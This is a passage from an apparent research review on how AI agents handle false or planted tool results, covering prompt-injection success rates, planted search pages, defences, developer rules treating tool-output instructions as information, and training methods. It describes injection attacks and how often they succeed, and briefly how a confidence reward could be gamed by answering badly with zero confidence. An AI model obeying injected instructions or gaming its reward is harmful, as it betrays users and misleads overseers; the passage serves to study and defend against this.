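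Further searches lowered GPT-4.1-mini's failure rate when it was forced to make them. With tool calling, its overall failure rate stayed near 74% whether the limit was three, six or nine searches, because it usually stopped early. When the researchers forced it to use all its searches, the rate fell to 50% with three, 44% with six and 37% with nine. The later searches returned only real results, so an attacker who could plant a page in every search would probably succeed more often.

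Users would have had trouble spotting the failures. With tool calling, a model rated the apparent usefulness of the answers at an average of 92.2 out of 100 when the agent had received the unreliable page and 91.4 when it had not.

### Prompt-injection rates in 2026

Newer models resist injection better, but the published success rates depend heavily on the task and on how many attempts the attacker gets. VentureBeat reported the figures that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed, even without extra safeguards. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, the 200-attempt figure was 57.1%.

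The success rate rose from 17.8% to 78.6% more slowly than it would have if every attempt had the same independent chance of success. Eight attempts would then have been enough to reach 79% (1 − 0.822⁸ = 0.79). Some attacks must therefore have had a good chance on every attempt while others kept failing, a difference that can't be seen in the single-attempt average.

Anthropic tested its next generation of models in June 2026. According to Digital Applied (2026), attacks on coding agents succeeded 0.41% of the time against the new model, compared with 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8, in a test with 200 attempts per scenario. The attacker adapted the attacks in response to the model's behaviour. Anthropic also reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a prompt-injection benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. Even a 0.41% rate can be dangerous if it applies to each attempt,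 because an attacker would then have a 56% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 independent attempts.

Rates from different tests don't reliably show whether models have improved. The newer Opus 4.8 had a rate of 2.09% in coding, compared with 0% for Opus 4.6, probably because it faced harder attacks. Anthropic also relied partly on a new benchmark when it reported that Claude Sonnet 5 resisted injection better than Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (July 2026) reported that the company's latest models already scored close to the maximum on common robustness tests, so OpenAI had trained another model to search for new attacks.

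OpenAI reported on 7 October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol was 99.99% robust against direct injection and 97.13% robust against indirect injection, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). In indirect injection, the instruction arrives in outside content, such as a web page or an email. The remaining 2.87% is about one attack in 35, which matters for an agent that reads thousands of pages. Cross also cites EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract data without any action by the user.

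These figures measure only how often models obey injected instructions, so a model could score perfectly on every test and still believe whatever it reads. Claude Opus 4.8 came close to this pattern. Its injection rate in coding was 2.09%, but it adopted 49.2% of the plausible false answers in Yang and colleagues' search test. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed and several sites repeated each false answer.

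### What the defences leave open

Many defences limit what an agent can do instead of what it believes. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* explains that an attacker needs both a way to influence the agent and an action that is dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending information to a third party. OpenAI wants to prevent such actions from happening silently. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* recommends human approval for payments, data exports and other risky operations.

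This approach can stop the unwanted hotel booking, whether it began with a hidden instruction or a false price, if the user sees the real price before approving it. It does not protect a user who only asked what a room costs, because answering a question is not a dangerous action.

Another defence is to remove injected orders before the agent reads the page. This stops the agent from obeying them but can make its beliefs less accurate, because an order addressed to AI agents is good evidence that the page is dishonest. Suppose 5% of pages on a subject are deceptive, and such an order appears on 20% of the deceptive pages but only 0.2% of the honest ones, perhaps because some honest pages quote an attack as a warning. The likelihood ratio is 100, so the order raises the probability that the page is deceptive from 5% to 84%, and the agent should hardly believe the price on the same page. The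 agent loses this evidence if software deletes the order without telling it, so it would be better for the software to report that the order was there.

Filters can also look for unreliable pages. Dong and colleagues asked GPT-4.1-mini to check each search result before the agent saw it. It caught 44.2% of the planted pages and cut the failure rate by roughly half in the two agents tested, mostly because nobody had tried to disguise the pages. A warning in the agent's prompt helped very little. GPT-4.1-mini could recognise many of the pages when that was its only task, but it often used them when answering the user.

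### Developers' rules on tool results

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents describing how they want their models to behave, and both documents deal more firmly with instructions in tool results than with claims. The central part of OpenAI's document, the Model Spec, is the chain of command. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the chain of command gives every instruction an authority level so that the model can decide which to follow when instructions conflict. The October 2025 version gives tool outputs no authority by default, so a model should treat an order in a web page as information about the page (OpenAI, 2025). But the chain of command ranks only instructions, so it can't determine how far a model should believe a claim in a tool result, such as a false price.

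OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged" from the previous version, although the list of main risks now includes manipulation by third parties. The new version also has a section on using context, which covers tool results, files, stored memories and earlier conversations. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), the model should not use context just because it is available, and should weigh its usefulness against risks, for example that it is out of date, open to misreading or unsuitable for the audience.

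This comes close to asking the model to weigh evidence by reliability, since an old page is more likely to be wrong. But most of the principles KIberblick lists are about whether to use or reveal a piece of context, especially personal information. They don't cover how much a single report should change a belief, or whether several reports share an origin.

One example in the new section does involve a doubtful claim. An agent has permission to pay invoices automatically, but it should ask the user before paying if the bank details have changed. The new account number may be false even if the invoice contains no hidden instruction. If the invoice is for $2,000 and there is a 5% chance of fraud, paying without asking has an expected cost of $100, while asking takes only one message. The agent therefore needs to check the new details even if it thinks they are probably right. KIberblick also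 quotes OpenAI's caution that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out Anthropic's intentions for its Claude models. Claude should act on instructions from Anthropic, the businesses that build on Claude and users. It should treat instructions from any other source, such as documents, search results and tool outputs, as information and not as commands. If a user shares an email that contains a request, for example, Claude should consider the request when deciding how to help the user, but should not simply carry it out.

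Under the constitution, Claude should also trust no channel of information more than is warranted, and should consider how easily someone could tamper with it. This is general guidance to weigh information by reliability. It supports distrusting a page that anyone can edit, but an honest page can still be wrong because it is out of date or rests on one guest's visit. Claude has to judge how much weight to give such a page.

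## Prompts and labels that change how evidence is weighed

Developers' general rules leave the weighing of an honest but thin page to the model. Someone who builds an agent can add more specific guidance, such as an instruction to check surprising results or a label that gives the reliability of each page. Such guidance may make the agent reject true results as well as false ones, so a test has to report both how often the agent adopts false results and how often it answers correctly when the results are true. If a share f of the results is false, the guidance raises overall accuracy only when

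f × (errors avoided on false results) > (1 − f) × (errors added on true results)

### Instructions to compare, verify or disclose

Yang and colleagues planted errors in search results, sub-agent reports and program output, and tried three instructions on six of the models they tested. "Compare" told the agent to identify the claim its answer depended on and check it against what it already knew. "Verify" told the agent, when a result conflicted with its knowledge, to make one clearly different follow-up query that might find independent evidence against the result. "Disclose" told the agent to describe any unresolved conflict to the user and say which claim it had used. The table gives accuracy when the tool's results were correct and the adoption rate when they were false, averaged over the six models.

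| Tool and measure | No instruction | Compare | Verify | Disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, accuracy | 94.2% | 90.9% | 94.2% | 93.3% |
| Search, adoption | 75.4% | 67.6% | 70.0% | 72.0% |
| Sub-agent, accuracy | 68.1% | 63.7% | 69.9% | 66.4% |
| Sub-agent, adoption | 39.0% | 29.3% | 35.2% | 38.0% |
| Code, accuracy | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Code, adoption | 40.2% | 31.2% | 30.4% | 38.6% |

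The Verify instruction was the best of the three overall because it lowered adoption of errors with every tool without reducing accuracy. The Compare instruction lowered adoption further in search and summaries but made agents worse at using correct results. Even with the better instruction for each tool, agents adopted 29% to 68% of the errors.

The search figures overstate the effect of Compare. The adoption rate counts only runs in which the agent received the false answer, and the instruction changed which runs those were. GPT-5.4-mini's rate fell from 72.0% to 56.1%, largely because with the instruction it received the false answer on 85 additional questions and adopted it on only 13 of them. On questions where it received the false answer both with and without the instruction, its adoption rate fell by only 3.1 points. Across the six models, counting only such questions reduces the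 effect of Compare from 7.8 points to 5.3 and that of Verify from 5.4 to 4.0.

Compare prevents 5.3 adoptions per 100 false results but loses 3.3 correct answers per 100 true ones. Even if every prevented adoption becomes a correct answer, by the formula above Compare improves overall accuracy only if more than about 38% of search results are false, a rate few search engines reach.

The models behind this average differed greatly. With the Compare instruction, Qwen3-30B's accuracy with correct search results fell from 90.7% to 71.5%, while the average for the other five models barely changed, from 94.9% to 94.8%. Qwen3-30B also received the false answer on only 204 of the 418 questions, compared with about 378 without the instruction. It had probably begun to answer from memory instead of searching, and its accuracy from memory is only 42%.

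The best instruction also depended on the model. With program output, Verify roughly halved GPT-5.4-nano's adoption rate, from 60.4% to 31.3%, but only lowered GPT-5.4-mini's from 48.8% to 41.3%. Compare had a larger effect on GPT-5.4-mini, lowering its rate to 23.7%, while GPT-5.4-nano's fell only to 53.3%. In search, Verify clearly helped GPT-OSS-20B and Muse Glimmer but made little difference to the other models.

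Both instructions ask the agent to use its own knowledge, and they helped most on subjects it knew about. Compare cut adoption by 12.6 points on questions whose answers never change and by 4.3 points on questions whose answers change quickly. In the summaries, Compare cut the adoption of false claims about nineteenth-century novels from 33.0% to 11.4%, but for papers published after the models' training, adoption fell only from 58.2% to 54.1%. Verify had no effect on those recent papers. An agent with no knowledge of a subject can't notice a conflict, so an instruction that depends on noticing one won't make it doubt a thin result.

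The test probably understates how much Verify can help in search. Yang and colleagues altered every relevant passage, so a follow-up search found the same falsehood, whereas a search of the open web might find a page that contradicts it.

Adoption is a poor measure of how well Disclose works, because an agent that explains the conflict and then chooses the false claim still counts as adopting it, even though its user is better off than one who gets no warning. In Muse Glimmer's summaries, Disclose raised the adoption of false claims from 49.9% to 61.5%, but it also raised accuracy when the reports were correct from 75.1% to 83.1%. The summaries may simply have kept more of each report, true or false.

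### Labels on search results

An agent that knows nothing about a subject could still discount a result if the tool also returned a reliability rating. Yang and colleagues labeled each false search result and told the agents to consider the label. Some labels named a source (Wikipedia, Reuters, Reddit or X), and others gave a reliability of 0.10, 0.50, 0.95, "Low" or "High".

The labels made little difference. Average error adoption was 75.4% without a label, 74.9% with "High" and 70.3% with "Low". The gap between "High" and "Low" was statistically significant, and all six models adopted fewer errors with "Low". Adoption was 71.5% for a stated reliability of 0.10 and 73.7% for 0.95, a difference that was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The words may have worked slightly better than the numbers because they don't require interpreting a score. Changing the source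 name had almost no effect, with adoption at 72.2% for Reuters and 72.0% for Reddit.

A single source that is right one time in ten should rarely displace an answer the agent already has. In this test, however, several results agreed. If an open question has many possible answers, poor sources are unlikely to make the same mistake independently, so an agent that assumed the sites were independent had some reason to believe them even when they were labeled 0.10. A better test would give one result a low label and a contradicting result a high one.

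Much of the benefit came from the instruction to consider the labels rather than from their content. GPT-OSS-20B's adoption fell by 7 to 15 points with every label, including "High" and Reuters. When Yang and colleagues kept the labels but removed the instruction, average adoption stayed between 73.8% and 75.8%, and none of the average differences was significant. Search providers that attach reliability scores can't assume that agents will use them unprompted.

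The labels appeared only on false results, so their effect on true results is unknown. Real labels would sometimes be wrong, and a "Low" label on a true result would presumably make some agents reject it.

### Rating an outlet before changing an answer

A prompt can also ask the model to produce the reliability score itself. Ashkinaze and colleagues, whose Learn2Discern benchmark attributes numerical claims to news outlets, tried four such changes to their prompt:

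- The step-by-step prompt asked the model to reason before it gave a new answer.
- The rating prompt asked it to score the outlet's reliability first.
- The Bayesian prompt told it to treat its earlier answer as the prior and the outlet's reliability as the strength of the new evidence.
- The defence prompt asked whether its original answer had been correct and told it to keep that answer if so.

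The rating prompt made the models' updates follow the outlets' reliability more closely, but source discernment still reached only 0.089, partly because the ratings were only moderately accurate.

The Bayesian prompt also improved source discernment, but it made the models change their answers too much and abandon more correct ones. Both prompts instructed the model to update significantly for highly reliable sources, moderately for moderately reliable ones and minimally for the rest. That advice was often harmful in this benchmark, because four claims in five were false even when the prompt attributed them to an excellent newspaper. Larger updates towards reliable outlets would do less harm on the real web, where those outlets are usually right.

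The defence prompt raised the share of correct answers that models kept when a claim contradicted them. This measure leaves out wrong first answers, so a model that refused all new information would score 100%. Step-by-step reasoning improved two of the truth-related measures.

### Restating the facts and giving a rule

Ashkinaze and colleagues' prompts ask for a judgement and an update at once, so it is hard to tell which part of the wording mattered. Zhang and colleagues, who swapped the track records of two disagreeing observers, tested the parts separately. They ran three Qwen models on all 500 of their fictional cases and added different text just before the final question. One version restated the relevant facts in prose, including each observer's record, the quality of the evidence and where each report came from. Another listed the same facts by source in a ledger. A third added to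 the ledger an instruction to consider reliability, quality, independence and timing, not to count repeated reports as corroboration, and not to decide by the order of the text alone. As a control, they also added irrelevant text about as long as the ledger.

The table shows how many percentage points, out of a possible 100, the model's choices moved when the researchers swapped the track records.

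| Added text | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Irrelevant text | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Facts in prose | 0.2 | 25.6 | 13.6 |
| Facts in a ledger | 0.2 | 25.2 | 17.8 |
| Ledger and rule | 0.6 | 64.4 | 65.0 |

Restating the facts helped both 27B models, although it added no new information. Arranging those facts in a ledger added little. The rule had the largest effect, raising the score by a further 39.2 points in Qwen3.5-27B and 47.2 points in Qwen3.6-27B. Both models could already identify the better observer almost every time, but they needed to be told that the difference between observers should affect their choice.

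The 9B model ignored track records in every version, although it too could usually name the better observer. It did respond to the part of the rule about independence. Replacing a second report from a shared observation with one from a separate observation moved its choices by 36.2 points with the ledger alone and by 58.2 points with the rule. A developer who tested only the handling of copied reports would conclude that the rule works for this model.

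The rule can also reduce the effect of another factor. In Qwen3.5-27B, it lowered the effect of when an event happened from 82.3 points to 70.5, still above the 52.0 points with no added text.

The disputed cases have no agreed right answer, so a higher score shows that a model gives more weight to track records, not that its judgement is better. The closest test of accuracy uses cases that a trusted record settles. All three models answered these correctly every time, with or without the added text. The rule therefore did not make them discount decisive evidence, but these cases were too easy to reveal a small drop in accuracy.

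In Qwen3.5-27B, the irrelevant text alone cut the effect of claim order from 41.8 points to 16.0. Without this control, a researcher might have credited the whole improvement to the restated facts. *RAG-Stress* (2026), a test of how far models rely on retrieved passages, guards against a similar error by comparing two prompts that differ only in the clause on how to use sources. Its scoring also includes answers that match neither the true nor the planted value, so a prompt can't improve its score by making the model evasive.

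### Scoring sources before the model reads them

Software can apply a reliability score itself instead of relying on the model to do so. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a simple way to do this for health questions:

1. The system assigns each document a source type with a fixed reliability score. The score is 0.95 for peer-reviewed work, 0.90 for government pages, 0.75 for established news, 0.70 for organisations' reports, 0.50 for blogs, 0.40 for users' posts, 0.35 for unknown sources and 0.30 for AI-generated text.
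2. If the model is to read k documents, the system retrieves the 3k documents whose text is most similar to the question. With only k candidates, the scores could not change which documents the model sees.
3. It multiplies each document's similarity by its reliability score.
4. It passes the k documents with the highest products to the model.

Suppose a user asks whether a herbal remedy interacts with a blood-pressure drug, and the model will read only one document. A blog post has a similarity score of 0.90 and a government leaflet has 0.60, so a search that ranks by similarity alone would choose the blog post. Multiplying these scores by weights of 0.5 for the blog post and 0.9 for the leaflet gives 0.45 and 0.54, so the model reads the leaflet instead.

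A wrong source type can undo this benefit. An AI-generated page with a similarity of 0.80 scores 0.24 and loses to the leaflet if it is labelled correctly, but it scores 0.76 and wins if it is labelled as a journal article. The page would also have won without any reliability scores, but the developer may trust it more once the filter has approved it.

The scores can be wrong even when every label is right. The paper presents them as assumptions about health sources rather than values learned from data. A forum post that answers the question exactly, with a similarity of 1, scores 0.40 and ranks below any peer-reviewed article with a similarity above 0.42, even one about a different drug. All peer-reviewed work gets 0.95, so a trial with 20 patients counts as much as one with 2,000. Five reprints of one news story each get 0.75.

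Multiplication changes only the order of the documents, which is its main limitation when evidence is thin. If every candidate is a blog post, each similarity falls by half and the order stays the same. The model then reads the best-matching post just as it would have without reranking, unless the system also gives it the score. Reranking helps when a better source is available, but models already handle that situation fairly well. In Ahdritz and Kleiman's tests, they usually preferred an encyclopedia to fan fiction but repeated the fan fiction when they had nothing else.

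A system could also learn the scores from experience. *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* (2025) describes one that keeps a score for each source and updates it from users' feedback on the answers. A source's score rises when its documents contribute to correct answers and falls when they contribute to errors. A developer can set how much the score influences the ranking.

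A running total can depend on how often a source is used. If each correct answer added one point and each error took one away, a source that was right 60 times in 100 would have 20 points, while one that was right 9 times in 10 would have 8. Dividing by the number of uses would rank the second source higher, but its score would still be based on ten cases. The feedback also has to be accurate, and users often can't tell whether an answer is right. In Dong and colleagues' tests, answers looked about as useful when the agent had read an unreliable page as when it had not.

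### Calculating the update outside the model

Reranking controls what the model reads but not how much the model updates on it. Another approach is to write down the probabilities and calculate the posterior. The arithmetic is no longer the hard part for models that reason or run code. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that models violated Bayes' rule without reasoning, but gave nearly exact posteriors over ten pieces of evidence with it. Running code extended this to problems with no simple formula, and the models recognised which problems needed code without being told.

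*Bayesian control for coding agents* (2026) applies the idea to programs that an agent has written. It keeps a probability that the program is correct and updates it from several checks. Suppose half of the agent's programs are correct. A set of automatic tests passes 95% of correct programs and 30% of wrong ones, while a reviewing model approves 80% of correct programs and 60% of wrong ones. If the checks err independently, the results justify these beliefs:

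| Tests | Reviewer | Odds that the program is correct | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Approves | 3.17 × 1.33 = 4.22 | 0.81 |
| Pass | Objects | 3.17 × 0.50 = 1.58 | 0.61 |
| Fail | Approves | 0.071 × 1.33 = 0.10 | 0.09 |

In each of the last two rows, one of two checks succeeded, so a system that only counted successful checks would treat the two cases as equal, even though the justified beliefs are far apart. On average, the Bayesian method was 6.5% better than the next-best method at identifying wrong programs, and its advantage was clearest on hard problems. On problems of medium difficulty, using the tools' plain success rate worked best.

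The calculation is accurate only if its rates are. If the tests actually pass 80% of wrong programs, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 1.19 instead of 3.17. When both checks succeed, the correct belief is 0.61, but the system still reports 0.81. The result is also too high if the reviewing model was given the passing test results, because its approval would no longer be independent evidence.

A developer can estimate these rates by running the checks on programs already known to be right or wrong. It is much harder to estimate how often a given kind of web page contains a given kind of mistake. *AlphaBet* (2026), a forecasting agent, deals with this partly through its instructions. The agent must run code that states its current belief before each search result arrives. After reading the result, it must assess the source's reliability, the date and whether the facts are new or come from a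 source it has already used, then explain how the result changed its belief or why it didn't. The instructions also forbid inventing likelihood ratios "to make an update look Bayesian".

The record of beliefs before and after each result makes mistakes easier to find. A developer could look for cases where a copied article moved the forecast, or where two articles of very different quality moved it equally. But the model still judges the quality of each article, and a bad judgement can distort the forecast even when the code calculates correctly.

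In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), the model updates its own probability estimate after each step and writes it into fixed fields with a summary of its evidence. The paper acknowledges that this only resembles Bayesian updating, because the system has no explicit likelihoods. The fields help the model keep track of what it has read but don't ensure that it gives weak evidence little weight.

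### Requiring a second source

A developer who can't estimate reliability might tell the agent to answer only when two sources agree. The Verify instruction is similar, but it applies only when a result conflicts with the agent's prior beliefs. A strict two-source rule would also cover subjects on which the agent has no prior beliefs.

In the hotel example, two independent sources that are each right 65% of the time agree in 0.65² + 0.35² = 54.5% of cases. The rule leaves the other 45.5% of questions unanswered, which raises the accuracy of the answers from 65% to 78%. This loses little information, because two equally reliable sources cancel out when they disagree.

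The rule is less reliable when the second page copies the first. If half of the second pages are copies, the two pages agree in 77% of cases, but their shared answer is right in only 69% of those. If all of them are copies, the agent answers every question and is right 65% of the time, yet it can still cite a second source. Software that removes copies before the agent counts its sources would help, though it misses some.

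The rule also blocks good evidence when no second source exists. The hotel's own page may be the only one that mentions dogs, and such a page might be right 95 times in 100, but an agent that must find two sources would withhold the answer. It would still report an outdated listing if it found the same one on two travel sites.

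## Training models to weigh evidence

A prompt doesn't change the model itself, so a model that ignores how reliable its sources are needs the same reminder in every task. Training could remove this habit, but may also have created it, because developers usually train agents with tools that work. If the search results in training are right 95% of the time and the model's memory is right half the time, an agent that always accepts the results scores 95%. An agent that spotted every false result and answered from memory instead would score 97.5%. Spotting false results is hard to learn and adds at most 2.5 points, so training may teach the model to accept whatever its tools return.

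The evidence for this hypothesis is mixed. In tests by Yang and colleagues, models accepted far more false numbers from a code executor than from a user, which could reflect either a trained habit or justified trust in Python. In the pilot study by Xuan and colleagues, training with search made a small model more confident in its wrong answers, as the hypothesis predicts. But training with code made it less confident in them, even though an interpreter is far more reliable than a search engine.

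Training copies of one model with tools of different reliability would directly test whether that reliability determines how much the model trusts them. Yang and colleagues came closest to this test with Gemma-4-12B. They used distillation, in which a student model learns to match the word probabilities of a teacher model. In three versions of the training data, roughly 10%, 25% and 80% of the examples contained false search results. The student adopted 79.1% of plausible false answers before training, and 80.6%, 82.2% and 81.3% after training on the respective versions. If reliability determined trust, adoption should have fallen as the share of false results rose, but it changed little.

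This is only weak evidence against the hypothesis, because the training damaged the model. Its accuracy with correct search results fell from 93.1% to between 58.6% and 73.0%, and it received the false answer on at most 180 of the 418 questions, compared with 359 before. A student model also copies its teacher's mistakes, so if the teacher accepts false results, training on more of them will not teach the student to discount them.

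### Training on false search results

Yang and colleagues also tried three standard training methods on Qwen3-30B, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-4-31B.

- Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example responses. One version used 194 successful runs with correct search results. A second version added 64 runs in which Qwen3-30B had resisted a false result.
- Preference optimisation trains a model to make one response more likely than another. The researchers used 327 pairs of responses to the same false search results, and preferred the response that resisted them.
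- Reinforcement learning lets the model write its own answers and strengthens the behaviour that earns a reward. The model answered 452 questions, once with correct results and once with results that contained a false answer, and earned the reward for a correct answer in either case.

The table shows how often each model then adopted plausible false answers, with its accuracy on correct results in brackets.

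| Training | Qwen3-30B | GPT-OSS-20B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.1% (92.8%) | 68.8% (94.5%) | 67.2% (95.5%) |
| Fine-tuning, correct results only | 81.9% (91.6%) | 80.9% (83.5%) | 61.2% (88.3%) |
| Fine-tuning, with examples of resistance | 78.6% (90.7%) | 78.6% (85.6%) | 71.6% (91.9%) |
| Preference optimisation | 78.4% (91.1%) | 67.4% (93.8%) | 66.1% (95.2%) |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.6% (92.1%) | 71.3% (94.7%) | 68.1% (95.5%) |

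Preference optimisation was the only method that lowered adoption in all three models. Its largest reduction was 4.7 points, in Qwen3-30B, but it also lowered that model's accuracy on correct results by 1.7 points. Even if every prevented adoption became a correct answer, the model's overall accuracy would rise only if more than about 27% of search results were false. Reinforcement learning raised adoption in two of the three models, although all three changes could be due to chance.

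Fine-tuning only on correct results, which is close to the situation in the hypothesis, raised GPT-OSS-20B's adoption rate by 12.1 points. But it lowered Gemma's rate by 6.1 points, more than preference optimisation did in any model, and reduced Gemma's accuracy by 7.2 points. Both models were trained to imitate runs from Qwen3-30B, so they may have picked up its general habits as well as its reliance on search results. *When to Trust Tools?* (2026) describes this as a general weakness of supervised fine-tuning, which ties a model to the patterns of tool use in its training examples.

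The smaller differences in the table are unreliable. Untrained GPT-OSS-20B adopted 81.4% of the plausible false answers in the main experiment but 68.8% in this separate evaluation, a gap as large as any effect of training. The training also used only a few hundred examples, which is very few by commercial standards, so more training might have a larger effect.

The reward may explain why reinforcement learning had so little effect. The method compares four answers to the same prompt and reinforces the better ones. In three quarters of the prompts with false results, no result gave the true answer. If the model doesn't know the answer either, all four attempts fail and it learns nothing from the comparison. In the remaining quarter, four of the five results were correct, so following the majority was enough. The model could therefore learn to reject a false result only on questions it could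 answer from memory. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) raises the same problem for agents in use. Agents with persistently misleading tools did worse than matched agents that received no evidence, but an agent that rejects a bad result still needs another reliable basis for its answer.

### Signs of false results inside the model

The models may already have some of the information that training failed to make them use. Yang and colleagues recorded the internal activity of the same three models just after the code executor returned its first output. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, on this activity to distinguish correct outputs from false ones, using only runs in which the model went on to accept the output. Given one run with a correct output and one with a false output, the probe identified the false one 99.3 to 100% of the time.

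This near-perfect score doesn't prove that the models doubted the false numbers, because the probe may have relied on superficial signs, such as an unexpected minus sign or a long decimal where the true result is short. The researchers also tested the probe only on arithmetic, which a model can check more easily than a search result.

To test whether this internal difference could change behaviour, the researchers tried activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity while it writes. The pattern was the average difference between activity after false outputs and activity after correct ones, and they tested it on 100 new problems. In Qwen3-30B, steering at quarter strength cut adoption from 58% to 45% and raised accuracy with false outputs from 23% to 29%, while accuracy with correct outputs stayed at 100%. At full strength, adoption fell to 3%, but the model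 answered only 10% of problems correctly when the executor was working.

The other two models gained less. In GPT-OSS-20B, adding the pattern at full strength cut adoption by 15 points but raised the share of runs without a usable answer by 18 points, and accuracy did not improve. In Gemma-4-31B, adding it at quarter strength barely changed adoption and lowered accuracy with false outputs from 17% to 7%. Subtracting it at half strength should have made Gemma more trusting but raised that accuracy to 36%, so the pattern does not work as a simple control for doubt.

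### Why correct answers are a weak signal

Rewarding correct answers has a more basic limitation that better data would not fix. Suppose an agent must answer yes-or-no questions on which it has no view of its own. Half of the questions come with a report from a source that is right 95% of the time, and the other half with a report from a source that is right 65% of the time. The agent should always give the reported answer, but with more confidence when the source is more reliable. The table compares three agents that always give the reported answer.

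| Stated confidence | Correct answers | Expected calibration error | Squared error against the outcome | Squared error against the justified belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or 65%, depending on the source | 80% | 0 points | 0.138 | 0 |
| Always 80% | 80% | 0 points | 0.160 | 0.023 |
| Always 100% | 80% | 20 points | 0.200 | 0.063 |

A reward for correct answers is the same for all three agents, so it gives the third no reason to become more like the first. Such a reward can teach an agent to weigh sources only when the weight given to a source changes which answer is best. For example, if the agent were 80% sure of the opposite answer, it should accept the better source's report and reject the other's.

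Calibration error distinguishes the third agent from the first two, but it doesn't distinguish those two from each other, even though the second ignores sources completely. The squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one) does distinguish them. The gap is small, though, and an agent would need many examples to detect it because each outcome is partly luck. Comparing stated confidence with the confidence the evidence justifies removes the luck, but this only works where someone can calculate the justified confidence.

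An experiment with explicit probabilities supports this argument. In *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on three kinds of evidence: tables of past cases, descriptions of the weather and clinical notes. They knew the correct probability of the event in each task, such as severe hail. One version of the training rewarded the model for stating a probability close to the correct one, measured by squared distance. Another rewarded only its decisions, such as whether to issue a hail warning, given how bad a false alarm and a missed storm would each be.

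Rewarding the model for its decisions improved those decisions in all three tasks but hardly improved its stated probabilities. This is striking because the penalties for errors varied, so the rewards carried much more information about the right probability than a simple reward for correct answers would. If the penalty is 3 for a false alarm and 7 for a missed storm, for example, the model should issue a warning whenever the probability of hail is above 30%. Other penalties gave thresholds from 10% to 90%. When the model had to state its probability before deciding, this training helped much less. Sun and colleagues suggest that the model had learned a shortcut from the evidence to the decision.

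Another possible reading is that the decisions improved because the model did weigh the evidence better, without getting better at reporting the result. The probability a model states may not match whatever it relies on when it decides. Either way, the outcome doesn't help a user who reads the agent's stated confidence.

Rewarding accurate probabilities, by contrast, improved the model's beliefs more than its decisions, unless the model could see its stated probability when it decided. Splitting the training examples between the two rewards improved both beliefs and decisions. Llama-3.1-8B showed broadly the same pattern.

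### Rewarding honest confidence

Xuan and colleagues added confidence to the reward in a method they call Calibration Agentic RL (RL stands for reinforcement learning). The agent searches, gives an answer and states its confidence q, from 0 to 1. Apart from a penalty for badly formatted responses, it receives

correct answer: 1 + β₁ × (1 − (1 − q)²)

wrong answer: −β₂ × q²

The constants β₁ and β₂ set how much confidence affects the reward. If they are equal, the agent's expected reward is highest when q equals its true chance of being right. If β₂ were twice β₁, false confidence would carry a heavier penalty, and an agent with a 65% chance of being right would maximize its expected reward by stating 48%.

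The extra 1 for a correct answer prevents the agent from cheating by giving a bad answer with zero confidence. An earlier design gave 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtracted the squared error of the stated confidence. Under that design, an honest agent with probability p of being right expects a reward of only p². On a hard question, raising its chance from 0 to 0.2 raises its expected reward by only 0.04, so it loses little by cheating. With the new reward and both constants set to 1, the same improvement adds 0.24. Qwen2.5-3B answered 43.1% of the Natural Questions set correctly after ordinary search training, 22.3% with the earlier design and 45.5% with the new one.

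The researchers trained three small models to search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, then tested them on new factual questions with either that copy or live web search. The table compares ordinary search training, which rewards correct answers, with the new method. The last column shows how often the model was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one.

| Model and search tool | Accuracy | Expected calibration error | Right answer ranked above wrong |
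|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, Wikipedia | 34.8% → 36.6% | 61.0 → 19.2 points | 70% → 76% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Wikipedia | 40.7% → 40.9% | 44.1 → 15.0 points | 78% → 84% |
| Qwen3-4B, Wikipedia | 42.2% → 41.8% | 28.7 → 10.6 points | 87% → 93% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, live web | 76.2% → 76.2% | 21.3 → 17.5 points | 66% → 82% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, live web | 70.3% → 71.0% | 20.4 → 17.6 points | 83% → 79% |
| Qwen3-4B, live web | 85.3% → 85.0% | 14.0 → 3.4 points | 83% → 77% |

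With Wikipedia, the method cut calibration error by about two thirds with almost no loss of accuracy. The same reward helped Qwen2.5-3B when it solved mathematics problems with code, though on the hardest set its calibration error fell only from 69 to 57 points.

The results on the live web are less convincing. Calibration error fell in all three models, but two of them became worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. The models gave far more correct answers with live search than with the old copy of Wikipedia, although Xuan and colleagues present live search as a noisier environment. So the test shows that the training carries over to a better tool, but not how the models would respond to one that often misleads.

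The training data also gave the models little chance to learn which sources to trust. Every passage came from Wikipedia, so a model could learn that some questions are harder than others, or that some passages don't answer the question, but not that an encyclopedia deserves more trust than a forum. The reward would favour learning this if the training data included both kinds of page and the forum's answers were wrong more often.

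### Learning from an ideal observer

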